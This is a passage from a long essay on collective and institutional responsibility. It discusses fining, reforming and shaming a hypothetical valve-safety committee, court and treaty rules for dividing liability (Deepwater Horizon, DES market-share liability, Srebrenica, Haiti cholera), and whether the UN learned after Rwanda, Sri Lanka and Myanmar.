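| B | Voted for two years without reading the reports | 30% | 9 million |
| C | Supplied flattering test results | 20% | 6 million |

A pays most and C least, though C is most at fault and A least. The cost then passes to shareholders, staff who lose their bonuses, and perhaps customers. A would have good reason to complain, but not to refuse to pay if it agreed to the formula when it joined. The firms could write a fairer formula that made a member pay more if it had misled the others. This might also make C more careful, since under the existing formula its competitors pay most of the fine for its dishonesty. A fine small enough for the committee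 to pay from its own budget would avoid the unfairness but would hardly punish anyone. Unlike damages, a fine does not usually go to the injured worker.

**Forced reform** tends to match fault better. A court could order the committee to give outside engineers a vote and to hire someone to compare crack reports. All three firms would pay for this, but C would lose the freedom to pass off flattering results, while A would get roughly what it had asked for. Reform is also the obvious remedy for de Haan's disabled groups, since it restores the ability they gave up. But members may leave if the order doesn't bind them, and new rules may change little. Hormio imagines Atlantis adopting an equal opportunities plan for its 200 warehouses while managers are relaxed about carrying it out.

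Public shaming costs the authorities almost nothing, but its effects are hard to control. If A sells under a famous name while C's valves sit unlabelled inside other firms' machines, most of the embarrassment falls on A. Practical Ethics' *Bring Back Shame* (2025) describes research that distinguishes moral shame, which is about falling short of one's standards, from image shame, which is about looking bad. People who felt moral shame tended to want to make amends, while those who felt image shame tended to want to hide what had happened. A press campaign against a brand seems more likely to cause image shame. Shield (2023), in *How Should We Respond to Shame?*, argues that shaming is very hard to justify because shame often does psychological and moral damage. That damage would fall on the delegates and staff, since a committee has no psychology to damage.

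Shaming can also produce an empty apology. *The Epistemic Harms of Botched Apologies for Past Wrongs* argues that when institutions apologise without repairing anything, they risk deepening the harm, because the apology can silence victims and serve the perpetrators. An injured worker might reasonably prefer more frequent inspections to an apology.

The harshest penalty is dissolution, though a guilty member may welcome it. C would be free of a committee that was about to examine its test results. The committee's employees, if it had any, would lose their jobs, and small firms that relied on its standard would have to write their own. Dissolution makes sense for a consortium whose purpose is harmful, such as a cartel that uses safety as a cover. Dissolving a useful but badly run consortium would destroy the body that could have fixed the problem.

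### Whether group blame shelters the members

Erin Miller worried that people stop looking for culprits once they have a company to blame. Punishing a group gives its members a more direct way to protect themselves. The firms could let the committee plead guilty and pay in return for an end to the investigation, and C's test results might never come out.

Erskine and Pettit give the usual reply, that blaming a group does not remove its members' responsibility. So C can be fully to blame for falsifying results, and the committee fully to blame for not checking them. The University of Vienna proposal reports a further argument, that a sloppy culture may excuse a company's employees but not the company itself.

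The reply does not account for limits on money and attention. A prosecutor who spends two years on the committee has two fewer years for C, and 30 million from the committee may satisfy the public. So people who blame a group need to keep asking about its members, and a court that settles with a consortium should not promise in exchange to leave the firms alone.

### Shame among people who did nothing wrong

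Some of the people who feel worst after an institution fails had no part in the failure. In 2019 it became clear that the Dutch tax authority had wrongly reclaimed childcare benefits from parents on a large scale, with severe consequences for many of them. The government resigned over this in January 2021. An academic who had helped train tax officials told Erasmus Magazine, in *The benefits affair is also the consequence of a societal trend* (2021), that the authorities had done nothing to put matters right for an unprecedented length of time.

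*Shame in Response to Institutional Failure* (2026) asks whether officials who had nothing to do with the reclaims could fittingly feel ashamed of them. Standard accounts of shame do not easily explain how they could. The article compares three explanations and prefers one based on identity. A person's job can be part of who she is, so a tax official may see the authority's wrong as a stain on part of her own life. The article adds that this shame is valuable because it can help reform the culture that produced the injustice.

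Feeling ashamed is therefore different from admitting fault. Hazlett (2024), in *From Doxastic Blame to Doxastic Shame*, argues similarly about beliefs that something can be shameful in a person who is not responsible for it. An official who had never handled a benefits case could be ashamed without deserving any blame, and it would be wrong to punish her because she felt ashamed.

There is less evidence that such shame leads to reform. Molines and Perrier found that bad press made French police officers ashamed, and that this shame led them to behave in more exemplary ways, especially if they were strongly motivated by public service. But the study was about officers' conduct, not changes to police rules, and officers who make a point of being exemplary may be improving the force's image more than fixing its faults. *Working with pride in the shadow of shame* (2025), based on fieldwork at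 Danske Bank at the height of its money-laundering scandal, examines the strain between the emotions staff had to show and those they felt. Staff who must look proud may find it hard to use their shame to change anything.

A consortium has less of this shame to draw on. Few people identify with a joint committee that meets four times a year, and most of A's employees may never have heard of it. They might be ashamed if A's valve burst, but if C's did, they would probably just be relieved, even though A's delegate helped to set the interval. A consortium with its own long-serving staff is more likely to have people who care about its failures.

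## How courts and treaties divide liability within a group

Someone hurt by the burst valve needs compensation, so judges have to divide liability before anyone settles whether the committee is an agent or can feel guilt. Governments face the same problem when states and international organisations cause harm together. The solutions differ mainly in how far they depend on treating the group as an entity distinct from its members.

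### Who pays when one firm is bankrupt

Suppose a court finds A, B and C all at fault for the 100 million in damage and sets their shares at 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and A then goes bankrupt.

If each firm owes only its own share, the customer loses A's 60 million. Under joint and several liability, each firm owes the customer the whole sum, and the customer can collect it from whichever firm has money. A firm that pays more than its share can then claim from the others.

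| Rule (millions) | A bears | B bears | C bears | Customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own share only, all firms solvent | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Own share only, A bankrupt | 0 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Joint and several, A bankrupt, B and C divide A's share | 0 | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Joint and several, A bankrupt, C pays everything and recovers only B's own share | 0 | 30 | 70 | 100 |

In the third row, B and C split A's missing 60 million three to one, in proportion to their own fault, so B bears another 45 million and C another 15 million.

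The last row looks harsh on C, which was 10 per cent at fault. The usual defence is that somebody has to bear the cost of A's bankruptcy, and the customer did nothing wrong. This is more convincing if C chose to work with A and could have checked A's finances than if the two firms never dealt with each other. Many American states have limited the rule for defendants with small shares of fault. An industry can also arrange in advance to share the cost, as American nuclear operators do by pooling their insurance.

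Neither rule requires the three firms to form a group agent. Joint and several liability resembles Zimmerman's view that each person who pushes the boulder is fully responsible. But C can recover money from B, so the law treats C more like a guarantor than like someone guilty of everything.

### Percentages after the Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 a blowout at the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* and killed eleven workers. BP directed the drilling, Transocean ran the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement and helped monitor the well. In 2014 Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana put BP's share of the fault at 67 per cent, Transocean's at 30 and Halliburton's at 3.

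The judge set these figures by weighing the number and quality of each party's faults and the part each fault played in the accident, as the law required. Transocean's crew had misread a crucial pressure test, but BP had caused the false reading by using leftover material to save money, and had told the crew to change their usual method. Transocean made its later errors within minutes, during a crisis that BP had created over a much longer period.

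Halliburton's conduct over the cement was "egregious", and it included destroying computer simulations after the accident. Barbier still assigned it no fault for this, because he found that the cement had not caused the blowout. This reasoning matches Feinberg's test of contributory fault. Halliburton's 3 per cent share of the fault was for failing to monitor the well.

BP's conduct was reckless, which raised the question of punitive damages. Under the precedent that bound Barbier, a company owes these only if the recklessness came from corporate policy, or if a policymaking official took part in it or approved it. The two employees most at fault, a supervisor on the rig and an engineer onshore, did not make policy. Barbier thought BP should still count as the wrongdoer, since somebody at BP had to interpret the test and "who that person is should have little legal significance". French would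 probably agree, because BP's own arrangements gave these employees the decision. Barbier had to follow the precedent, but he found that BP would have owed punitive damages under the rules of two other federal appeals courts.

The percentages also did not determine who paid. BP had promised in its contracts to cover some of Transocean's and Halliburton's liabilities, and Barbier enforced the promises, so BP had to bear cleanup costs that Transocean owed the government. Anadarko, an oil company that owned a quarter of the lease but did not help run the well, later had to pay a $159.5 million penalty although the judge did not find it culpable.

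### Blasting caps and joint control of a risk

A judge can set percentages only after finding out what each firm did. Sometimes nobody can even tell whose product caused the injury.

Between 1955 and 1959, thirteen children in ten American states were hurt when they found blasting caps, the small charges that set off dynamite. The explosions often destroyed the maker's mark. The children sued six manufacturers, which made up almost the whole American industry, and their trade association, the Institute of Makers of Explosives. They alleged that the makers knew from the association's figures that about a hundred such accidents happened each year. The makers had considered printing a warning on each cap, rejected the idea, and lobbied against laws that would have required it.

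In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Hall v. EI Du Pont De Nemours & Co., Inc* (1972), Judge Jack Weinstein refused to dismiss the case. The makers argued that they could be jointly responsible only if they had conspired to do harm or formed a venture that shared profits. Weinstein replied that firms can control a risk together without sharing profits, and that the children could prove joint control in any of three ways:

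- an explicit agreement about warnings and other safety features;
- parallel behaviour from which a court could infer a tacit agreement;
- independent adherence to the same industry-wide standard.

Liability based on a common standard would cover the valve makers who copied their interval from the same old manual without speaking to one another. Weinstein did not think a common standard would always be enough, but he thought it could be when the victim cannot identify the maker.

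The children would have to show that one of the six had probably made each cap, and that all six had been careless in similar ways at about the same time. Each firm would then have to prove that the cap was not its own. Weinstein warned that what was fair for five or ten producers might be "manifestly unreasonable" for thousands. He was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, not whether the children should win.

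He thought a single manufacturer was unlikely to collect national accident figures, so it was sensible to require precautions from the industry and its association. This reasoning about forward-looking responsibility does not depend on whether an industry can deliberate. He then used it to decide who should pay for a past harm.

### A drug with two hundred makers

Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Sindell later developed a malignant bladder tumour. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and pharmacists supplied whichever brand they had in stock. Sindell sued eleven companies but could not show that any of them had made her mother's pills.

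The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) considered three existing theories and rejected all of them:

1. In a case from 1948, two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, and the court held both liable because nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. But both possible culprits were in court. In Sindell's case, the real culprit might easily have been one of the companies that she had not sued.
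2. Sindell argued that the companies had acted together because they relied on one another's tests. The court answered that copying rivals is normal in industry, and that on her argument almost any manufacturer would be liable for the defects of all the others.
3. The court declined to apply the blasting-cap theory to 200 firms that had not delegated safety to an association. It also thought it unfair to hold a firm liable for following industry standards that the government had largely set.

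The court then adopted a new rule by four votes to three. A victim who sues the makers of a substantial share of the product can recover from each a percentage of the damages equal to its market share. A company is not liable if it proves that it did not make the dose in question, and one had already done so by showing that it did not produce DES until after Sindell was born.

Suppose the valves carry no maker's mark, and A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market. If 100 valves burst and each burst costs 1 million, B pays its 30 per cent share, or 30 million. That is roughly the harm its own valves did, if all three makes are equally likely to burst. The rule works less well for a single burst that costs 100 million, because B still pays 30 million although there is a 70 per cent chance that another firm made the valve. Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a company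 could have to pay when it had probably played no part in the victim's injury. The majority's best answer works only when there are many victims, as there were with DES.

Feinberg accepted that the law should leave the lucky partygoers alone. Market-share liability instead charges each careless firm for the risk it created, whether or not its product hurt the victim. It assumes only that somebody can add up the firms' sales, not that the firms form a group. The Supreme Court of California later limited this liability, holding in 1985 that a company with 10 per cent of national sales did not have a substantial share. In 1988 it held that each maker owes only its own share, so a victim who sues the makers of 90 per cent of a drug cannot recover more than 90 per cent of her loss.

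### A trade association that gave bad advice

In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court held an association itself liable. William Snyder caught HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in August 1984, several months before a direct test for the virus became available. Some blood banks were already using indirect tests to reject donors with signs common among people at risk of AIDS. The association, whose members collected about half of the nation's blood, had refused to recommend these tests. A jury found it 30 per cent liable, which came to $405,000 of Snyder's $1.35 million in damages. The other defendants had settled or left the case.

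The association pointed out that it had never handled the blood, and argued that it had merely taken the wrong side in a scientific debate. The judges replied that it had sought responsibility for the safety of blood. It inspected and accredited its members, and the state relied on its inspections when renewing licences. The head of the blood bank that supplied Snyder's hospital called the association's standards "basically the Bible", and testified that his staff would have used any test it recommended. In January 1983, one of the association's doctors told colleagues that a recent case made it more likely that blood could spread AIDS. Two months later he assured the public that the chance of catching AIDS from a transfusion was remote.

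Defenders of group agency should like this decision best, because the association had knowledge, a policy and a fault of its own. It was liable for its own failure to give advice, not for the blood bank's wrongdoing. But the court considered how far other people relied on the association, not whether it could outvote its members, so a body with weak powers and a strong reputation could also be liable.

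This rule could discourage firms from setting up such bodies, since a committee that publishes no standards cannot be held liable for a bad one. Justice Garibaldi, dissenting, would have made the association liable only if it acted in bad faith, because it did much of the work of a regulator. According to the American law firm Reed Smith (2000), a California court held in 1999 that the same association owed a patient no duty.

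The valve committee could pay such a share only out of the firms' contributions, unless somebody had made it buy insurance.

### The tobacco companies as one enterprise

In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in the American government's case against the main cigarette manufacturers, finding that they had coordinated their research, marketing and public relations to deceive people about the dangers of smoking. She applied the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress passed in 1970 mainly to deal with organised crime. RICO forbids people and companies to run an "enterprise" through a pattern of crimes such as fraud. A group that is merely "associated in fact" counts as an enterprise, even if it is not a legal body.

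On appeal, the D.C. Circuit's *US v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009) confirmed that corporations can form such a group. A few weeks later, in a case about a gang of bank thieves, the US Supreme Court held that the group needs no chain of command and can decide by majority vote, consensus or even a show of strength. Erskine would not call such a group an agent, but Collins, who accepts bargaining as a procedure, might do so.

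The law does not have to settle whether a group itself can be blamed. The defendants were the cigarette companies, not the enterprise, and their offence was running it fraudulently. Under RICO, courts describe the wrong in terms of the group but hold its members liable, much as Seumas Miller counts one killing and ten killers in his example of the heavy lever.

FindLaw's *A Judge Accepts a Claim Paralleling the Mafia and the Tobacco Industry* explains that the appeal court had decided during the case that civil orders under RICO must address future conduct, so Kessler could not make the companies give up their past profits, as the government had wanted. She ordered them to publish corrective statements instead. The appeal judges upheld the companies' liability but, as Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2009) notes, not that of the Council for Tobacco Research and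 the Tobacco Institute, the industry's joint bodies. Both had ceased to exist by then. Orders about future conduct can do little to a defunct body, which gives courts one more reason to keep the member firms in the case.

### What members owe for an organisation of states

In 2011 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted a set of articles on the responsibility of international organisations. Courts have drawn on these articles, although they are not a treaty.

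An organisation is responsible under the articles if conduct that the law attributes to it breaks one of its international obligations. When a state lends its soldiers or officials to an organisation, their conduct counts as the organisation's if the organisation has effective control over it. By analogy, if B lent an engineer to the valve committee, the committee would be responsible for his mistakes only if it, rather than B, had actually directed that work.

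Member states are not liable for an organisation's wrongs simply because they belong to it. For example, the International Tin Council, an organisation of states that bought tin to keep the price up, ran out of money in 1985. Its creditors sued the member governments in Britain, and in 1989 the House of Lords rejected their claims because the Council's debts were its own. A member is liable, however, if it has accepted responsibility towards the victim or led the victim to rely on it, and even then the victim is normally expected to turn to the organisation first. Members are also responsible for their own conduct, such as using the organisation to get round one of their own obligations.

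The articles define an organisation partly by its separate legal personality and do not require that it can deliberate or outvote a member. On this definition, the UN remains a legal person when Russia casts a veto, whereas Erskine thinks its moral agency lapses. The G20 has no legal personality, so the articles do not apply to it, and only its members can be responsible.

### Srebrenica and the 10 per cent

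In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia that the UN had declared a safe area, and murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. A lightly armed Dutch battalion had been guarding the town as part of a UN force. About 5,000 refugees, including some 350 men, got inside the battalion's compound. The Dutch soldiers helped move the refugees out, and the Bosnian Serbs took the men and killed them.

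Relatives of the victims sued both the UN and the Netherlands. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the UN was immune regardless of what it had done, which left only the Netherlands as a defendant. The next year, in a case about three other victims, the court held that the Netherlands had effective control over the relevant acts of its soldiers once the evacuation was under way. It also said that the same conduct could in principle be attributed to both a state and the UN. By the same reasoning, an engineer's mistake in a consortium could be attributed to both B and the committee.

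In July 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the Dutch soldiers should have let the 350 men choose to stay in the compound. But the court thought that the Bosnian Serbs would probably have found and taken them anyway, and put their chance of escaping at 10 per cent. So the Netherlands owes the families 10 per cent of their damages. An appeal court had put the chance at 30 per cent.

This figure is a different kind of percentage from those in the Deepwater Horizon case. Barbier divided the fault for an accident among the companies that caused it, while the Dutch judges estimated the chance of survival the men lost when the soldiers denied them the choice. They did not decide that the Netherlands had 10 per cent of the fault and that the UN, or the killers, had the other 90. Even if the UN had been just as much at fault, its immunity would have left the families with the same 10 per cent.

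The soldiers would not be responsible at all under Mohsen and Naumov's strict test, since they could not have guaranteed the men's survival. The Dutch approach seems fairer, because a small chance of living is worth something. Its weakness is that a court has no good way to tell a 10 per cent chance from a 20 per cent chance, and the higher figure would double what each family receives.

### The 2020 principles

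The Dutch international lawyer André Nollkaemper and several colleagues published the *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* in 2020. The principles are scholars' proposals and are not legally binding. They cover cases in which several states or organisations commit a single wrong together, as well as cases in which they commit different wrongs that together cause one injury. The International Law Commission had said little about the second kind.

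On this account, parties share responsibility when each breaks its own obligation and contributes to an indivisible injury. Each then generally owes the victim full reparation and can seek contributions from the others, which is close to joint and several liability.

The principles treat each party as a responsible person, but not the group itself, so they fit coalitions of the willing and the G20 better than the 2011 articles do. They would also fit three valve makers who each broke a duty of their own, whether or not they had formed a committee. But a right to full reparation has little practical value without a court that can order it, and states and the UN can often refuse to appear before one.

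### Cholera in Haiti

In October 2010, cholera broke out in Haiti near a camp of Nepalese UN peacekeepers, where sewage had leaked into a river. The disease killed about 10,000 people and made some 800,000 ill. A UN-appointed expert panel avoided blaming anyone in its 2011 report, but its members later concluded that the peacekeepers had most likely brought the disease.

Thousands of victims claimed compensation from the UN. Under a 1946 convention, the UN is immune from national courts but must offer another way to settle private claims against it. Its agreement with Haiti also provided for a claims commission, but nobody ever set one up. In 2013 the UN refused to consider the claims, saying they would involve reviewing political and policy matters. American courts then dismissed the victims' lawsuit because of the UN's immunity. Philip Alston, an independent human rights expert who reported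 to the UN, called its position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating".

In December 2016 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to the Haitian people, saying that the UN "simply did not do enough" about the outbreak and its spread and was profoundly sorry for its role. The UN accepted moral responsibility to the victims but still not legal responsibility. When a party bears only one of the two, it is usually legal responsibility, as when Feinberg's insurer pays for a theft that somebody else committed.

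The apology is some evidence that the UN believes it can owe an apology. But it is vague about what the UN did wrong. The UN admitted a slow response when it said it did too little about the outbreak, and "our role" could refer either to that response or to bringing the disease. The UN also described its payments as help for the victims, not as compensation they could claim, which suggests that it was accepting forward-looking responsibility more readily than blame.

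Ban proposed spending $400 million, about half on treatment, clean water and sanitation, and the rest on the people worst affected. The UN relied mainly on voluntary gifts from its members, which covered only a small part of the sum. If a court had ordered the UN to pay, its members would have been expected under the 2011 articles to provide the money as far as the UN's own rules required. No court did, so each government could decide how much to pay toward the UN's moral responsibility.

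## How institutions learn after moral failure: the United Nations

When Ban apologised to the Haitians, most people would have expected the UN to take better care next time. Anyone who demands that an organisation do better assumes that it can work out what it did wrong and change. If it can't, the demand should go to its members instead. Whether an organisation can learn therefore affects whom it makes sense to blame. On one theory, its ability to learn can even determine whether it is to blame for what it has already done.

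### The crash on Mount Erebus

French (1984) set out the theory in *The Principle of Responsive Adjustment in Corporate Moral Responsibility* and applied it to an air disaster. On 28 November 1979 an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. About six hours before take-off, staff had moved the end point of the route's last leg 27 miles in the computer, and nobody told the captain. He had plotted the old route on a map the night before and thought he was flying down a wide, flat sound. The air was clear, but a whiteout, an effect of polar light, probably made the mountain look like level ground.

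A royal commission put the blame on the airline's procedures more than on any member of staff. The division that planned the flights wrote none of its decisions down, and the chief executive ran the company by word of mouth. French thought this alone did not make the airline morally responsible. Nobody there had chosen to risk a crash, and after years of safe flying the directors had little reason to expect one.

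French's principle of responsive adjustment holds that whoever causes a harm without meaning to should change whatever led to it, and that a party that refuses without a good excuse becomes morally responsible for the original harm. French imagines Sebastian, who gets drunk and drives onto his neighbour's property. Once sober, he learns about the damage and goes straight back to the pub to get drunk. Sebastian can't say that he only means to get drunk, because he remembers the last time, so he means to get drunk *again*. French claims that this new intention takes in the old act and makes it Sebastian's own, though he does not claim that it makes the first accident deliberate.

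When French was writing, Air New Zealand had stopped flying to Antarctica but was still defending its procedures and blaming the pilot. French concluded that, if the commission's findings were right, the airline was responsible for the crash. He contrasted the airline with the Australian branch of Sharp, which advertised its microwave ovens as meeting a national standard that didn't exist. The sales manager had not asked the technical staff. After a prosecution, Sharp had the technical staff check every advertisement, and French thought this was enough to clear it of moral responsibility.

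If two airlines with the same procedures have the same accident and only one reforms, French's principle oddly makes only the other responsible for its dead passengers, although the two had behaved identically until the accident. It seems simpler to blame the unreformed airline for keeping a procedure it now knows to be dangerous, and for any deaths that follow. On either view, the valve committee can no longer say after the first burst that it had no reason to doubt the interval. A committee that already had the crack reports could not clear itself by shortening the interval afterwards, because French's principle applies to harms that nobody foresaw.

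French also allows an excuse for a party that is still incapable of changing. He didn't think companies could often use it, since they run on standard procedures and may adapt more easily than people do. An organisation whose members are governments or rival firms might have a better claim to it.

### Erskine's two stages

Erskine asks in *Intergovernmental Organizations and the Possibility of Institutional Learning* whether organisations of states can learn in anything like the way a person does. By learning she means change that is deliberate, internal, transformative and uncoerced. An organisation learns by first reflecting on its failure through its own procedures and committing itself to doing better, then making lasting changes to its structure.

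Suppose the valve committee holds an inquiry, accepts the finding that nobody was comparing the firms' crack reports, and resolves to fix this. These steps are the reflection and the commitment, and the committee completes the second stage when it amends its charter to create a post for someone who compares the reports. If the delegates only decide privately to read the reports more carefully, the committee itself has learned nothing, and the improvement will be lost when those delegates leave.

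Erskine requires that nobody coerce the change, which is a stricter standard than French's. Sharp reformed after a prosecution, which satisfied French, but a company that changes its rules only because a court makes it hasn't learned in Erskine's sense. Coerced change is hard to distinguish from voluntary change, since organisations seldom examine themselves without some outside pressure. It would be reasonable to let pressure start the reflection, so long as the organisation reaches its own conclusions.

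### Who does the learning

Erskine sets her account against two earlier ones, neither of which credits learning to the organisation as a whole. Jack Levy, an American political scientist, argued in 1994 that only individuals learn, and that an organisation changes when people inside it draw a lesson from experience and get it written into its routines. In a 1990 book on international organisations, Ernst Haas attributed learning to clusters of officials who come to share a new understanding of a problem.

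The three views have different implications when people leave. Suppose B's engineer discovers why the valves crack, persuades her counterparts at A and C, and gets the committee to require yearly inspections. Levy would say that she learned something, Haas that the group of engineers did, and Erskine that the committee did too, once it had accepted the finding and changed its rules. Ten years later all the engineers have retired, and the new delegates keep up the yearly inspections without knowing why. Erskine would say the committee still has the lesson. Levy could answer that nobody has it, and this objection has some force, because people are quick to repeal a rule when they have forgotten the reason for it. But the inspections still make the valves safer than they were, even though nobody now on the committee deserves credit for that.

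Erskine draws several further conclusions from her account.

**An institution can learn without making moral progress.** After losing a lawsuit, a committee might blame its written crack reports and abolish them. The change would be deliberate, structural and probably lasting, but it would make another burst more likely.

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who study how states come to follow moral norms, conceded that research on how individuals feel about esteem is hard to apply to states. Erskine thinks an organisation can learn without feelings such as shame. But she sees promise in an institutional version of agent-regret, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for the special regret felt by, for example, a lorry driver who has killed a child through no fault of his own. An organisation might show something like it by taking responsibility for investigating a harm before anyone has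 proved that it was at fault.

**An organisation can learn before its members do.** She calls this her most controversial claim, and Pettit's story of the workers' pay can help illustrate it. Their company bought the guard although every worker opposed giving up pay for it, and an organisation could adopt a lesson from an accident in the same way. But the story doesn't show that an organisation can learn when none of its members has learned anything, because most of the workers accepted each point in favour of the guard.

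An informal association cannot learn, because it has no procedure for reflecting as a body and no structure to change. When a coalition of the willing breaks up, its member states can each learn from the experience, but the next coalition may have different members and no records of the last one. Firms that have only signed a pledge are in the same position. After a failure such as a burst valve, each firm can improve its own practice, or the firms can found an organisation, which could then learn.

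### The UN after Rwanda and Srebrenica

Erskine illustrates the two stages with the UN's response to the genocide in Rwanda and the murders at Srebrenica. In 1999 the General Assembly asked for a full account of what had happened at Srebrenica, and Annan commissioned the outside inquiry into Rwanda with the Security Council's approval. The Assembly and the Council then took up the reports themselves, which matters because an outsider's report is not by itself reflection by the UN. The Assembly welcomed the Srebrenica report in December 1999, and the Council discussed the Rwanda inquiry's recommendations at a formal meeting in April 2000.

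Structural change came more slowly. The reports had found the UN poor at collecting and analysing warnings, and in 2004 Annan created the post of special adviser on the prevention of genocide. In 2005 a summit of the UN's member governments endorsed the "responsibility to protect". Under this principle, each state must protect its people from genocide and similar crimes, and other states should be ready to act through the Council if that state manifestly fails. Erskine also counts as structural change the revisions to peacekeeping mandates, which followed a 2000 report by a panel led by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi.

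These examples differ in strength. The special adviser is a real addition to the UN's structure, though the role is only advisory. The responsibility to protect is closer to a promise and doesn't require any government to do anything in particular. Erskine herself cites a 2009 report in which Ban wrote that many of the institutional recommendations from 1999 "have not been fully implemented". The peacekeeping mandates are probably her best example, because they changed what soldiers could do.

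### Sri Lanka and Myanmar

In early 2009 the Sri Lankan army destroyed the Tamil Tigers, a separatist movement it had fought for decades. A UN panel later thought that up to 40,000 civilians might have died in the last months. The UN had offices in the country but no peacekeepers. Petrie (2012), in *Report of the Secretary-General's Internal Review Panel on United Nations Action*, examined how those offices had behaved. The Christian Science Monitor's *UN slams its own response to Sri Lanka's civil war* quoted his panel's verdict of "grave failure". Staff in the capital had not thought that preventing civilian deaths was their job, and their superiors in New York had not told them otherwise. Human Rights Watch (2012) highlighted the criticism by Petrie's panel that the UN had forgotten the lessons of the Rwanda inquiry.

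The reflection that Erskine looks for began at once. In *Statement on the Internal Review Panel Report on Sri Lanka*, Ban (2012) spoke of an obligation to "learn from our mistakes", and UN News' *UN will use internal review of activities in Sri Lanka* reported that senior advisers would go through the recommendations. The main result was the Human Rights up Front initiative, which Ban launched in 2013 and the UN adopted in 2014. According to Norris's *Given UN failings in Myanmar, where is Human Rights up Front?*, its aims were for all staff in every agency to treat preventing abuses as part of their work, for the agencies to work from a shared analysis of each country, and for the UN to talk more to governments about human rights.

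In 2017 Myanmar's army attacked the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, killing thousands of people and driving more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. The UN again had offices in the country but no peacekeepers. Two years later the Guatemalan diplomat Gert Rosenthal reported on the UN's conduct and found that its failures in Sri Lanka "appear to have been repeated in Myanmar", despite the initiative. Norris compares the two cases in some detail.

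| | Sri Lanka, 2009 | Myanmar, up to 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What the UN knew | Shelling, mostly by the government, was killing thousands of civilians | Years of warnings about violence against the Rohingya |
| What its most senior official in the country did | Refused to publish casualty figures | Discouraged public criticism and, according to the BBC, tried to keep human rights staff from visiting the area |
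| Why | To avoid alienating the government | To protect development work and access for aid |
| What headquarters did | Ban's advisers asked the human rights office to tone down its comments on casualties | Received conflicting messages from different agencies and set no common line |

Rosenthal's report provides limited evidence for a detailed comparison. He worked alone, made no field visits and had no remit to hold individuals accountable, as sixteen organisations complained in a letter that Human Rights Watch published. But they accepted his main findings and went further, writing that the UN's failure to carry out all of Petrie's recommendations had "set the stage" for what happened in Myanmar.

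Human Rights up Front had lost most of its support by then. A deputy secretary-general told governments in 2016 that its design was as "light and informal as possible", and parts of the UN never took it up. António Guterres, who succeeded Ban, did little in public to promote it. In 2018 China and Russia used the General Assembly's budget committee to block funding for a post in Guterres's office to run the initiative. Cecilia Jacob's *Sri Lanka 2.0* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2019) reports that the office then broke up the initiative's unit and spread its work among other staff. Governments also refused to fund a stronger role for the UN's senior official in each country. When they approved the related reform of the UN's development work, they did not mention preventing conflict or promoting human rights.

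### Failed learning or no learner

This record may show that the UN is able to learn and failed to, or that there was never a single body that could have learned. The Secretary-General's staff examined what had gone wrong but could not fund the remedy, and the governments that could fund it had not absorbed the lesson. The second reading fits Haas's account, since clusters of officials in New York clearly did come to a new understanding. If that reading is right, the UN can use French's excuse of incapacity, and critics should press Beijing and Moscow to change instead of the UN.

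But companies often have the same division. Engineers see a fault, the directors won't pay to fix it, and people say that the company failed to learn, because the directors are part of the company. The General Assembly is part of the UN in the same way. China and Russia could not have blocked the money if the other governments had insisted, because under the UN Charter a two-thirds majority of the Assembly can settle a budget question. The budget committee normally works by consensus because governments prefer to avoid such votes, and they put that preference ahead of Human Rights up Front. The UN could have kept the post, so the refusal counts as the UN's own. The two governments that objected are more to blame than those that gave way.

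However, the UN cannot remove the veto by learning from its failures, because amending the Charter requires the agreement of all five permanent members. Blame for that part of its record belongs with those members. According to Jacob, Rosenthal's report blames the governments that obstructed prevention as much as it blames the UN's administration.

Several of the faults in the table could have been corrected without extra resources. The official in Sri Lanka could have published the casualty figures, and headquarters could have told the agencies in Myanmar to agree on a common line. But officials had a reason to keep quiet. Aid agencies can work only where the government lets them, and an agency that speaks out may have to leave people without food or medicine. So a repeated mistake may not always mean that nobody learned from it. An official can know what Petrie wrote and still decide, in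 a new country, that access for aid matters more. Rosenthal thought this choice was partly false, because quiet diplomacy and public criticism can support each other. But the judgement is hard to make during a massacre, even with new rules.

The best evidence that the UN can learn comes from peacekeeping. When civil war broke out in South Sudan in December 2013, peacekeepers opened their bases to civilians, a risky decision that saved thousands of lives. In Kigali, UN troops had abandoned the people sheltering at the school. Norris reports that some people credit Human Rights up Front for the change, but Ban had launched it only weeks before the fighting began. The mission's mandate is a likelier explanation, because it authorised the troops to use force to protect civilians, which Dallaire's orders had not clearly done. The UN had put a lesson from Rwanda into the instructions of soldiers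 who had not been there, which is the kind of lasting change that Erskine describes. In Sri Lanka and Myanmar, applying the lesson depended on officials being willing to offend the host government, and their instructions did not require them to.

Hald, Gillespie and Reader (2025), in *Problems in dealing with problems*, offer a more general explanation of why organisations fail to correct faults they could have corrected. They used text-analysis software and close reading to study 54 British public inquiries published between 1990 and 2020. They divide what they call corrective culture into noticing a problem, understanding what it means, and acting to prevent harm. In the inquiries, widespread failures in all three across the organisation had let an original fault, such as risky or poor conduct, grow until the institution failed. Hald and colleagues conclude that an organisation needs strong,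 unambiguous feedback to make it face how badly it handles problems, as well as the immediate problem.

In Sri Lanka, UN staff noticed the deaths but did too little because they didn't see prevention as their job. In Rwanda, the failure was in noticing, because a warning had not reached the people planning the mission. The reforms after each disaster mostly addressed the fault that the latest inquiry had found. Governments' readiness to underfund reforms affected all of them. This was a fault in how the UN handles its faults, and no reform addressed it.

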